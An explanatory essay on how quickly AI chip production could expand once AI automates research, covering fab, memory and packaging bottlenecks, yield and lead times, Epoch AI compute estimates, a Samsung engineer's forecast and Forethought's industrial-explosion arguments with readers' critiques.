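# How fast chip production could grow after AI automates research

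## How AI chips are made and what a ramp time measures

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors specialized for the huge amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Leading examples include Nvidia's Blackwell series, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power. Most of the big AI companies want more chips than they can buy. Supply depends on a long chain of firms, several of which have few or no rivals, and it grows only as fast as the slowest link.

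AI systems have begun to do part of the research that leads to better AI. If they come to do nearly all of it, software could improve very quickly, and the supply of chips might then limit how fast AI improves. How fast that supply could grow depends on how long each part of the supply chain takes to expand, and on how much of that time goes to thinking, paperwork or caution rather than physical work.

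### From a design to a data center

To design an accelerator such as the B200, from the Blackwell series, Nvidia's engineers start with high-level requirements, turn these into an abstract model of the circuit's logic, and use design software to translate the model into a physical layout. They design for one manufacturing process, using a kit of technical data supplied by the fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Before sending the design to the fab, they simulate it, scan its code for errors and formally prove that parts of the logic are correct.

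*How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, estimates that all this takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, based on conversations with people familiar with chip design. It also gives the gaps between the deployments of Google's first four TPU generations, which were 27, 15 and 15 months. These gaps are a rough guide to design time at best, because design projects can overlap or pause. Google designs its TPUs with outside help. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), describes the US chip company Broadcom as a co-designer of proprietary chips with large data-center operators, including Google.

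The design phase ends with tape-out, the handover of the finished design to the fab. Nearly every leading AI chip is made by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), most of whose plants are in Taiwan. The layout first has to go onto photomasks, which work like custom stencils for the patterns on the wafer.

Wafer processing comes next. A machine coats a silicon wafer, 300 mm across, with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the coating, and a chemical developer dissolves parts of the coating, leaving gaps. Another machine etches away the material under the gaps. Further steps implant substances that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and clean it. These steps repeat with the next pattern, first to form the transistors and then to form the layers of metal that connect them. The full sequence has hundreds of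 steps, and a defect at any of them can ruin a chip.

Leading-edge chips, those from the newest manufacturing processes, need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for their finest patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these 165-ton machines, and the number it can ship separately limits how many leading-edge chips can be made. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, the process inside the fab is almost fully automated, and engineers and technicians oversee it, maintain it and make it more efficient.

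SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory used in AI chips. HBM consists of stacked memory chips with electrical connections running vertically through them. It sits right beside the processor so that data can move quickly between them. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and the amount per chip has risen from 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, to 192 in the B200 and 288 in its successor, the B300.

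The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC for advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory dies closely in one package. (A die is a single chip cut from a wafer.) TSMC's main version is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Testing and cutting the processor wafer takes one to four weeks. In tracing the components of AI chips, Epoch AI assumes that packaging, final assembly and testing then take about eight more weeks. It assumes about ten weeks in total from finished processor wafer to sold accelerator, within a range of 8 to 14. If a package fails, the memory and processor dies inside it are usually lost too.

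After that, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the accelerators into servers and racks, and a cloud provider or an AI company installs them in a data center. This last stage can be short. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and first revenue, and by the end of the year it had cut that to weeks.

An extra processor wafer is useless to a buyer without memory to put beside the dies. Epoch AI judged that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tightest constraint on the whole chain in late 2025. A year earlier, the tightest constraint was packaging. An estimate of how long it takes to add chip capacity therefore has to specify whether it covers processors, memory or packaging.

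### Lead time, cycle time, ramp and yield

*Lead time* runs from the decision to add capacity, or from an order, to usable output or delivery. People measure it between different events, so a lead time means very little without both endpoints. *Cycle time* is the time one wafer, or one machine, takes to pass through production. The ten weeks above cover only the later part of an accelerator's production, since Epoch starts counting once the processor wafer is finished.

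A *ramp* is the period in which a new line rises from first output to full output. *Yield* is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Epoch puts yields for processor dies at advanced processes at typically 50 to 85 percent, with large dies at the lower end, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. Packaging has a yield too, 95 to 99 percent for the older and simpler form of CoWoS. For an accelerator with a single processor die, the arithmetic is:

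accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

With 60 dies on a wafer and a packaging yield of 97 percent, a die yield of 50 percent gives 29 accelerators per wafer, and a die yield of 85 percent gives 49. That is 70 percent more output without another machine in the building. (No single production line has that whole gain ahead of it, since much of the range reflects differences between dies and processes.)

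Yield is one reason a fab's building can be finished long before the fab produces many chips. At full size, a hypothetical fab will process 20,000 wafers a month, with 60 dies on each. On opening day the building is complete, but it holds only a quarter of its machines, and a wafer takes three months to get through them.

| Months after opening | Wafers finished per month | Die yield | Working dies per month |
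|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 50% | 150,000 |
| 12 | 12,000 | 65% | 468,000 |
| 24 | 20,000 | 80% | 960,000 |

The fab produces no chips on opening day. Three months later, it makes less than a sixth of its eventual output. Packaging and the remaining steps take another ten weeks, so buyers receive their first accelerators more than five months after opening. If output rises evenly between the dates in the table, the fab makes about a quarter as many dies in its first year as it would in a year at full output. Its ramp time is 21 months, from month 3 to month 24, which excludes the years of construction before opening. A lead time measured to full output is two years longer than one measured to opening day.

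Between month 3 and month 24, the output of working dies rises 6.4-fold. Additional machines account for a factor of four and better yield for a factor of 1.6. The distinction matters for what AI could speed up, because the machines have to come from suppliers that must ramp up their own production, whereas yield improves largely because engineers work out why dies fail and make changes.

The newer form of CoWoS packaging that TSMC introduced for Blackwell started at lower yields, and Epoch AI reports that a change to a mask had resolved the problem by late 2024. Engineers still had to make the new mask and run packages through the line to see whether it worked, so even a fix that is mostly thinking ends with physical steps that take time.

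### The stock of compute and the yearly flow

New chips do several times the work of old ones, so the number of chips made is a poor measure of output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

"Compute" can mean the stock, which is all the computing power installed for AI so far, or the flow, which is the new computing power that chip companies sell in a quarter or a year. Fabs, memory plants and packaging lines determine the flow, which adds to the stock over time.

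Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the flow had grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024, which means it doubled about every nine months. The growth comes partly from making more chips and partly from making better ones. In 2023 the flow grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started to ship its next series, Rubin, but had not yet booked any sales of it in the quarter that ended in July.

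An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which still circulates, found that "computing capacity" had grown by a factor of 3.3 per year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI fitted both the earlier and the newer trend to the H100-equivalents sold in each quarter, so both describe the flow of new chips, even though "capacity" suggests the stock. The estimates differ mainly because the older one starts in 2022 and includes the surge of 2023, which the newer one leaves out. The newer estimate's nine-month doubling time is the better starting point for projections from late 2026, because the seven-month figure includes a one-time jump.

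Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales of AI chips at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips go into service some time after they are sold, so only about 16 million were running if the lag is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. The sales totals also leave out depreciation, which matters little while they grow this fast. The stock of chips tripled during 2025, and the compute installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024.

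When chip lines stop expanding, compute keeps growing, but its growth slows over a few years. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, then about 13 million were new that year. If sales then stayed at that level, the stock would still reach 33 million by the end of 2026, a rise of two-thirds, and 47 million a year later.

H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic, but a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its hardware research, includes a November 2026 analysis in which Jason Li found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. A forecast in H100-equivalents may therefore understate how much more work the new chips can do.

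### What it means for AI to automate research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing an AI laboratory's research and engineering without needing human researchers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) named AI that speeds up AI research as one way progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030.

The work in question is cognitive: having ideas, writing code, running experiments on computers and interpreting the results. Physical work would come later, if at all, because it requires capable robots and factories to build them. As recently as February 2026, the same report found that leading systems had trouble reasoning about physical space.

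In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aims to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. These targets are weak evidence of how much of the research AI already does.

Even after an AI laboratory automates its own research, automating research at TSMC or ASML would require those companies to give the AI systems access, share closely guarded data, and trust the results enough to process expensive wafers based on them. If they do, AI could affect the supply of compute through two feedback loops. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and manufacturing processes, and the resulting chips run better AI. This loop draws mostly on cognitive work, though someone has to make and test whatever the AI designs. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip capacity, which runs more AI. This loop requires concrete,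 lithography machines, and human or robot labor.

People who agree that AI research will be automated can still disagree widely about how fast chip production will grow. Some think that construction, machine-building and wafer processing can't be sped up much, so expanding hardware production will still take years even with much better engineering. Others think that much of the present delay comes from design, coordination, debugging and a shortage of skilled labor, and that AI and eventually robots will cut lead times substantially. A third group thinks it is a mistake to focus on new fabs, because computing power can grow a great deal through better chips and fuller use of existing factories.

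## The view that physical steps hold chip growth to years

People who expect chip production to grow slowly even after AI automates research point to physical delays that thinking can't shorten. A wafer takes months to pass through a fab. Concrete takes weeks to harden, and a new machine has to run for weeks or months before slow-developing faults appear. The chip industry already employs many good engineers, and on this view they spend much of a project waiting for physical steps to finish.

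### A forecast from inside a fab

An engineer who builds AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States has made a forecast based on this view. He supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed, arrives tomorrow. SEMI, an industry association, projects that the world's leading-edge capacity (processes of 7 nanometers and below) will grow by 14 percent a year. With AGI, he expects it to grow by 16.8 to 18.2 percent a year over the next two to three years. For chips of all kinds, he expects annual capacity growth to rise from 7 percent to between 8.4 and 9.1 percent.

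If leading-edge capacity grows 14 percent a year, it is 48 percent larger after three years. At his higher rates, it is 59 to 65 percent larger. AGI would therefore result in only about a tenth more capacity than there would be without it.

His forecast is low because of the physical steps involved, not because he doubts the AI. He thinks it might do the work of process, equipment and yield engineers 100 to 1,000 times faster than people do, so office work would effectively stop being a constraint. He also expects it to help with factory layouts, construction planning and the training of technicians.

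The first obstacle is the supply of machines. By his count ASML ships about 65 EUV machines a year, and buyers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. (He sometimes gives 65 as a quarterly figure, but the yearly one is right.) Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine with installation in the fab. Even if AI did all of ASML's design and planning, the company would still have to assemble, test and calibrate each machine. It would also still depend on specialized suppliers that grind optics and make parts at their own pace, and a big enough jump in orders would force some of them to build new factories first. Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution! SemiAnalysis founder* (2026) reports that the founder of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thinks the bottleneck on AI computing power has moved from packaging to EUV.

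To raise yield, the share of dies that work, engineers run production wafers through the line, work out why dies fail, adjust the process and run more wafers. Leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years of this. AI can shorten the analysis but not the time wafers spend in the fab. If each round takes three months in the fab and one month of analysis, an AI that does the analysis ten times faster would cut each round from four months to 3.1, and six rounds from 24 months to about 19.

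He doesn't think simulation could replace these rounds. The steps in a leading-edge process interact in ways that nobody fully understands, so a change at step 50 may cause defects at step 350. The cause may be contamination, a drifting machine, uneven materials or some combination, and the fab's sensors may not detect it. Some faults appear only in volume production. A pattern that printed well on test wafers may start to fail at 1,000 wafers a day. Quantum effects at the smallest dimensions add errors that, as far as he knows, current physical models can't fully predict.

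These are good reasons to think that fabs will always have to run some wafers, but they are much weaker evidence about how many rounds a fab needs. If AI learned as much from three rounds as people learn from six, the 24 months in the example would shrink to about nine, mostly because the fab would run fewer rounds.

Constructing the building also involves waiting. Concrete often needs around a month to reach full strength, particles in a new cleanroom take time to settle, and crews can't install machines until the structure is complete. The engineer estimates that construction takes 18 to 38 months, depending on the country, and expects AI to save three to six months through better scheduling and logistics.

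He thinks ordinary human research is very unlikely to produce humanoid robots within ten years, and he doubts they would help much even if AGI made them available sooner. In a fab that is already automated, they could take over only maintenance and repair. A robot that put the wrong seal into a $300 million machine would cause an enormous loss, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than one percent.

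Samsung's chip division has shown more interest in robots. In March 2026 the head of its AI center presented a vision of a future fab with AI and humanoid robots, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026). The presentation isn't evidence that the robots work. But the engineer's one percent is about robots inside a finished fab. Robots could matter a good deal more in building fabs and the machines that go into them, and the growth of capacity depends on how fast companies can do that.

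### How much weight the forecast can bear

The figures of 16.8 and 18.2 percent are 14 percent multiplied by 1.2 and 1.3. The engineer calls that uplift of 20 to 30 percent a guess, based on his experience and on what he has read about how long fabs take to expand. He didn't derive it from the delays he describes. After more than three years of building AI for fabs, he is 70 to 80 percent confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks, but much less confident about what AGI could do. He knows about yield firsthand. On other matters he relied partly on sources that the AI model Claude found, which he then checked.

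The forecast is more convincing because it covers a short period. If a fab takes 18 to 38 months to build and its lithography machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, then companies have already made the decisions behind most of the capacity that will open in the next two to three years, and an AI that arrived tomorrow could do little to change that capacity.

But his question is about the next decade, and over a decade a long lead time matters less. It delays new capacity without limiting how much can arrive at once. If companies start ten fabs in the same year and each takes three years, then ten fabs open three years later. Shortages of machines, parts, workers and money stop companies from doing this. So the long-run case for slow growth depends on how fast suppliers can expand, and very little on the time taken by physical steps such as the hardening of concrete.

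His 14 percent baseline covers all leading-edge capacity, including lines that make phone processors, whereas sales of AI compute have grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. AI compute can grow faster than fab capacity as long as chip designs improve and AI chips take up a rising share of wafers.

To his credit, the engineer lists what would change his mind:

- simulation good enough to predict yield without running wafers
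- a rise in ASML's output from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years
- concrete that reaches full strength in hours
- a way to print fine patterns that avoids EUV and that companies could manufacture quickly at scale
- cases from other industries, such as aerospace or pharmaceuticals, in which automation removed the need for physical trial and error

He sees no plausible path to such breakthroughs. The condition about ASML is the easiest to check, but he sets it too high. If EUV machines were the only limit on capacity and each machine kept doing the same amount of work, ASML would at first have to ship 30 percent more machines, or about 85 a year, to raise capacity growth by 30 percent. If it shipped 120, his forecast would be badly wrong, but his condition for changing his mind would still be far from met.

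### Why larger investments take longer

One of the engineer's reasons comes from Epoch AI, which argued in 2025 that the growth of compute would probably slow soon because larger amounts of compute take longer to obtain. A company that needs a thousand chips can often rent them within days. One that needs tens of thousands buys them and waits for delivery, and one that needs even more has to wait for buildings, power plants and eventually fabs to be built. The sums in the table are what a single AI company invests in compute, not the price of the fab or data center.

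| What the company has to wait for | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Delivery of its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of existing fabs | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

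Epoch AI measures these lead times from planning a new AI model to deploying it. For fabs, it starts the count when investors can credibly signal that they will pay and stops it somewhere between the first chips and full production. It admits that this is vague. The two years for an upgrade include 12 to 18 months of waiting for equipment, plus installation and production ramp-up. The longest delay in the table, four to five years for a new fab, includes roughly three years of construction, and much of the rest is permits and preparation.

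Epoch AI infers from these figures that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. That result depends heavily on the bottom row. Between buying chips and upgrading a fab, the lead time rises by a year and a half while the investment rises about 170-fold (from the middle of the range for purchases), or only eight months for each tenfold increase. Epoch AI also mentions eight months in its caveats, and allows that the true figure might be four months.

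A long lead time wouldn't slow growth much if companies ordered everything at once, but Epoch AI thinks investors won't let them. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data center cost nearly $10 billion. A thousand times as much compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earns and then decide about the next one.

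The return on an investment in compute isn't clear until the new AI is in use, so a longer lead time also postpones the next investment decision. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2 times per year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but with longer lead times Epoch AI expected it around 2035. A trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion, so if each tenfold increase simply added a year, the delay would be under two years. Epoch AI's delay is five years because the delays accumulate as the company grows.

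The five-year delay thus comes partly from physical steps and partly from investors' caution. If automated research made the returns obvious, investors might invest in much larger steps, but lithography machines would still take more than a year to arrive. Epoch AI similarly says that better benchmarks might let investors judge returns before deployment.

Epoch AI also lists ways to cut lead times. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for a crash program. In a heavily automated economy, robots might speed up construction and AI might improve project design, though Epoch AI calls this very speculative. It still expected overall that "lead times cannot be sufficiently reduced to prevent a slowdown."

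The same article contains the best evidence against that expectation. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. It used no advanced AI or new construction methods, which suggests that physical limits don't cause most of the usual delay in building a data center. Fabs are far more demanding to build, so the example doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to treat a typical lead time as a physical minimum.

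Sales of compute have not clearly slowed since then, but one more year of fast growth is only weak evidence against Epoch AI's view, because Epoch AI expected lead times to lengthen over several years. Epoch AI also left out the time needed to train enough workers. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, treats that training time as the main limit on chip production over the next decade.

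### An older forecast and the replies to it

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, takes the same view. It estimates the probability that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Its two authors listed the conditions that would have to hold by then, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had held, and multiplied the results to get 0.4 percent.

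One of the conditions was a massive expansion of chip and power production. The authors estimated a 51 percent chance that wafer production would grow enough, and a 46 percent chance that both chip and power production would. Like Epoch AI two years later, they said that lead times depend on the size of the order. They thought AGI was unlikely to solve the physical constraints.

The forecast's 46 percent chance that chips and power expand enough is close to even. The authors gave a much lower chance, 16 percent, that AGI would be cheap enough to run. If the expansion of chips and power had been certain, their total would have risen only from 0.4 to about 0.9 percent. The 46 percent is therefore more relevant than the total to whether chips will hold AI back.

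*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* drew long replies on the Effective Altruism Forum. One critic objected that the forecast's method required too many things to go right separately, when great success in one area could make up for failure in another. The critic also argued that if physical tasks are unusually hard to automate, AI will automate research first, and much of that automated research will then go into automating physical work.

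One author answered that "interaction with the real world will be a substantial bottleneck," and gave self-driving cars as an example. A company can run a million copies of its driving software in simulation, but the simulation is imperfect and mistakes on real roads are expensive, so it still has to send out fleets to drive millions of miles. The Samsung engineer made the same argument about yield.

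Other readers pointed out that the conditions are linked, since better AI would attract money for chips and help to make them. The authors agreed, but said their 46 percent estimate for chips already assumed that the earlier conditions had been met, and would otherwise have been much lower. They also put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41 percent, and one of them guessed 3 percent for 2053. They therefore expected physical constraints to cause a long delay, but not to be a permanent limit.

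In a further reply under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one author wrote that training an early AGI might take between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations. If so, chip production would have to expand hugely before AGI existed, so AGI couldn't help with that expansion. Only its predecessors could, such as better narrow AI or human-level AI that is too expensive for wide use. His experience with the AI of 2023 made him more confident that these predecessors wouldn't cause an "insane productivity explosion in the physical construction of fabs and power plants."

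The reply is sound if the compute estimate is right. But AI might automate research with far less compute, and the companies now plan as if it will. OpenAI's target date for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028. That was 29 months away when the company announced it, while Epoch AI allows four to five years for a new fab. If OpenAI comes close to that date, automated researchers will run on chips from fabs that already exist or are under construction, and they can work on the next expansion from its first day.

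## The view that automation will shorten the lead times

People who expect automation to shorten the lead times agree that a new fab takes years today, but they think this is a poor guide to how fast chip production will grow once AI does the research.

### Three feedback loops

The most detailed version of this view is in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper adds a software loop to the chip technology loop and the chip production loop. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software, which leads to better AI that can improve them further.

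Each loop has a delay between the work that AI does and the better AI that comes out of it.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Training a new model (about 3 months) | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Fitting new technology into fabs and making a stock of new chips (many months) | about 65% |
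| Chip production | All the work of supplying, building and running fabs | Building new fabs (years) | about 80% |

The authors expect AI to automate the software loop first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect the data for automating it from their own staff. Chip research comes second. It is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, the tasks are more varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production comes last because it includes everything from mining to running a fab, and so needs advanced robots.

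Delays also vary within a loop. Fabs can often start making a new Nvidia design immediately, but chipmakers can't use an improved EUV machine until ASML has built it and they have installed it. Similarly, automating the final assembly of a fab would have an effect much sooner than automating the long chain of suppliers behind an EUV machine.

The percentages are the authors' rough odds that a loop would keep speeding up after AI had fully automated it. That depends on whether doubling the input more than doubles the output. For software, their central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so in a simple model each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before. If the figure were 0.8, each doubling would take 19 percent longer. The estimates range from 0.4 to 3.6, so even odds that software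 progress would keep speeding up seem fair.

For chip technology, the historical record looks much better. Each doubling of the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The authors still give this loop only a 65 percent chance, partly because those inputs included equipment and experiments as well as thinking, and partly because chips are getting closer to physical limits. Chip production has the best odds because twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots raises output further.

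These odds exclude the effects of regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, and they don't forecast timing. The chip production loop is the most likely to accelerate, but it also starts last and has the longest delay. Even with an 80 percent chance of eventually accelerating, chip production could still grow hardly faster than it does now for several years.

### Gradual, bumpy and rapid

The paper describes three scenarios as fairly plausible. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

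In the gradual scenario, better software and better chips aren't enough to make progress accelerate, so AI also has to increase the number of chips. Because of the long delays, progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and becomes extremely fast only later. The bumpy scenario begins with a burst of software progress that slows after raising effective compute about a thousandfold, and further acceleration then has to wait for chips. In the rapid scenario, software alone raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to cut the delays in chip technology and production before software progress slows.

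Chip lead times therefore matter a great deal in the gradual and bumpy scenarios. They matter less in the rapid scenario, but only because it assumes that very capable AI can shorten them, so it illustrates the view without being evidence for it.

Forethought gives two reasons to think that a loop can go faster than its slowest component. One is that AI will automate the fastest components first, and the resulting progress will produce innovations that shorten the slower ones. The other is that many slow components contribute little to progress. Basic materials science, for example, can take a very long time to affect chips, but chip design and ASML's research seem to drive more of the progress.

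The second reason works for research, where one kind of progress can make up for another, but much less well for production. If a fab is missing its lithography machines, a faster construction crew won't help. The examples given for this reason all come from software and chip technology. So for chip production the argument depends on the first reason, that AI will shorten the longest delays. Some of those delays are at suppliers several steps away from the fab, where AI may be slow to arrive.

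### A tenfold gain from directing human workers

Davidson and Hadshar tried to quantify physical production in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Forethought calls it a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The note assumes that AI is cheap, abundant and able to think as well as the best people, while physical technology stays as it is today.

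Under these assumptions AI would first direct human workers, since that requires no new robots. Workers might wear phones or other sensors, through which AI could watch what they do and advise them in real time. It could also improve the running of whole factories and coordinate large projects. The authors estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold within a few years:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about 10

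The factor of two for workers comes from studies of people doing similar jobs, which suggest that the very best produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average. The factor of three comes from comparing highly productive firms with average ones, where the studies imply a ratio of 1.7 to 3.7. The last factor is based on the assumption that many people move into manual jobs after AI takes over their office work.

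In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader objected that metal and chemical plants typically run around the clock already, so better instructions wouldn't get much more out of them. The same reader doubted that the manual workforce could double, because manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide and many office workers would rather live on benefits than take a factory job. Other readers thought a tenfold gain was too low an estimate, because the best workers may be many times better than average or because workers in poor countries have much more room to improve. One author agreed that the estimate might be too low outside the United States, but wasn't sure that AI instruction could bring most workers up to the level of the best.

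None of the three factors applies well to a leading-edge fab. Fabs already run day and night with little manual work, and TSMC can't gain threefold by catching up with a better firm because it is already the best at what it does. AI direction could be more useful to the crews that build fabs, although new workers would need training and a finished building still can't be used until its machines arrive.

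### Robot factories that double in a year

Growth could continue past this one-time gain once robots can do physical work as well as people. It would then depend on how quickly robots and factories can produce more robots and factories. The authors estimate the first doubling time in two ways. (They print both formulas upside down and give billions where the data are in trillions, but their results match the correct versions below.)

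The first estimate compares the capital in factories with what the factories produce:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

In 2022, US manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and $2.6 trillion of value added, which is the value of its output minus the cost of the materials and services it bought. If all of that added value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing would duplicate its physical capital in about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6).

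This figure ignores the cost of labor, which is very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but the authors think that running factories day and night would more than make up for this. They treat the time it takes to build complex factories as a small correction. They also think better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The second estimate asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself:

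doubling time = cost of a robot ÷ value of its work per year

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

The authors consider five months too short for two reasons. First, the $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because firms spread that cost over many years. If they spread it over ten years today, doubling the number of robots in one year would require new factories to pay for themselves ten times as fast. Second, a five-month doubling would mean building factories in weeks instead of one to two years. Both problems become minor at a doubling time of about two years, so the authors raise their estimate to one to two years. They then halve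 it, assuming that half the cost of a robot today pays for human thinking that AI would do almost for free, which again gives about a year or less.

The two methods arrive at the same answer only after adjustments that are mostly judgment, so their agreement is not very reassuring. Before the adjustments, they give 25 months and 5 months. The paper puts less weight on the second method. It is also not quite consistent about the result. The main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, while the appendix puts it on the order of "a few years, rather than months or decades."

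One of them pointed out a larger problem in the comments. Both calculations implicitly assume that all output goes into building more capital, but people today consume about 80 percent of output. If that continued, doubling would take five years instead of one.

Energy may be another constraint. A reader noted that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate as much energy as it took to make, so a solar-powered factory that also builds its own panels can't double faster than that. Another reader replied that this limit applies to current panels and isn't a physical law, since some living plants double in days. But the estimate of one year is also about current technology, so the first reader's objection has some force against it.

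Some products have multiplied quickly with ordinary human labor. The numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years for a time, but the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

For leading-edge chips, a one-year doubling time would be far shorter than current forecasts imply. SEMI's projected growth of 14 percent a year implies a doubling time of more than five years, and the Samsung engineer's forecast with AGI implies one only slightly shorter, at a little over four years. If fab capacity itself doubled every year, sales of AI compute could grow much faster than they do now.

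Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to fall as production grows, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply. They guess that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after three doublings that took a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total.

A reader argued that very capable AI would learn more than people do from each robot it makes, so costs would fall faster. One author agreed that AI would learn more, but at first expected a single large gain, after which costs would again fall at the usual rate for each doubling. The author later allowed that AI might discover better ways of learning, so that its advantage over people would keep growing. The same uncertainty affects how many rounds of test wafers a fab would need to raise its yield.

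### From an average factory to a chip fab

Both estimates describe manufacturing in general. A reader commented on Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, in which Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same ideas, that the bottleneck in manufacturing has always been tooling and supply chains rather than design. That is especially true of chips. The first estimate assumes that a dollar of any output could become a dollar of any new capital. This simplification is tolerable for a plant that needs steel, motors and common machine tools. But a leading-edge fab needs EUV machines, and a car factory can't switch to grinding the mirrors for those machines.

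Another critic of *The Industrial Explosion* appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. The critic argued that cheap robot labor would make energy, raw materials and capital scarce and expensive. A co-author replied that the estimate already counts the work of getting new materials, and that in the past people found new deposits or substitutes when materials ran short. This is a good answer for copper but a weaker one for EUV machines, which have no good substitute at present. *The Industrial Explosion* itself warns that a type of capital that is slow to become cheaper could hold back the rest.

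Better data on the whole economy have since supported the one-year figure. Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, concludes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. His underlying study, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, traces what 398 US industries buy from one another, how much equipment each needs and how fast that equipment wears out. He finds a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants run around the clock and all output goes into growth, or 2.2 years with a plausible amount of consumption. Both figures allow for construction delays and more expensive energy and minerals.

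Binder considers this conservative because he assumes no new technology beyond what it takes to automate labor. In a later part of the series, he adds that firms chose today's production methods when labor was expensive and interest rates were low. These methods save on workers, leave room for human bodies, and rely on equipment that lasts for decades. If labor were almost free, firms could choose faster methods that already exist.

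But his one-year doubling applies to an economy already reorganized for growth. Machinery would make up about 17 percent of output there, compared with 1.1 percent in the United States today, and he finds that the transition would take several years. Chipmaking equipment is among the most specialized machinery, so expanding its production is unlikely to be the easiest part of that transition.

Long construction times slow growth in his model less than one might expect, because a builder pays for a factory bit by bit. On average the money is tied up for about half the construction time, so a fab that takes four years to build counts as a delay of two. If every structure in the economy had a two-year delay and all other capital a delay of half a year, the doubling time would rise from about 10 months to 18. Having more projects under way at once compensates for the wait.

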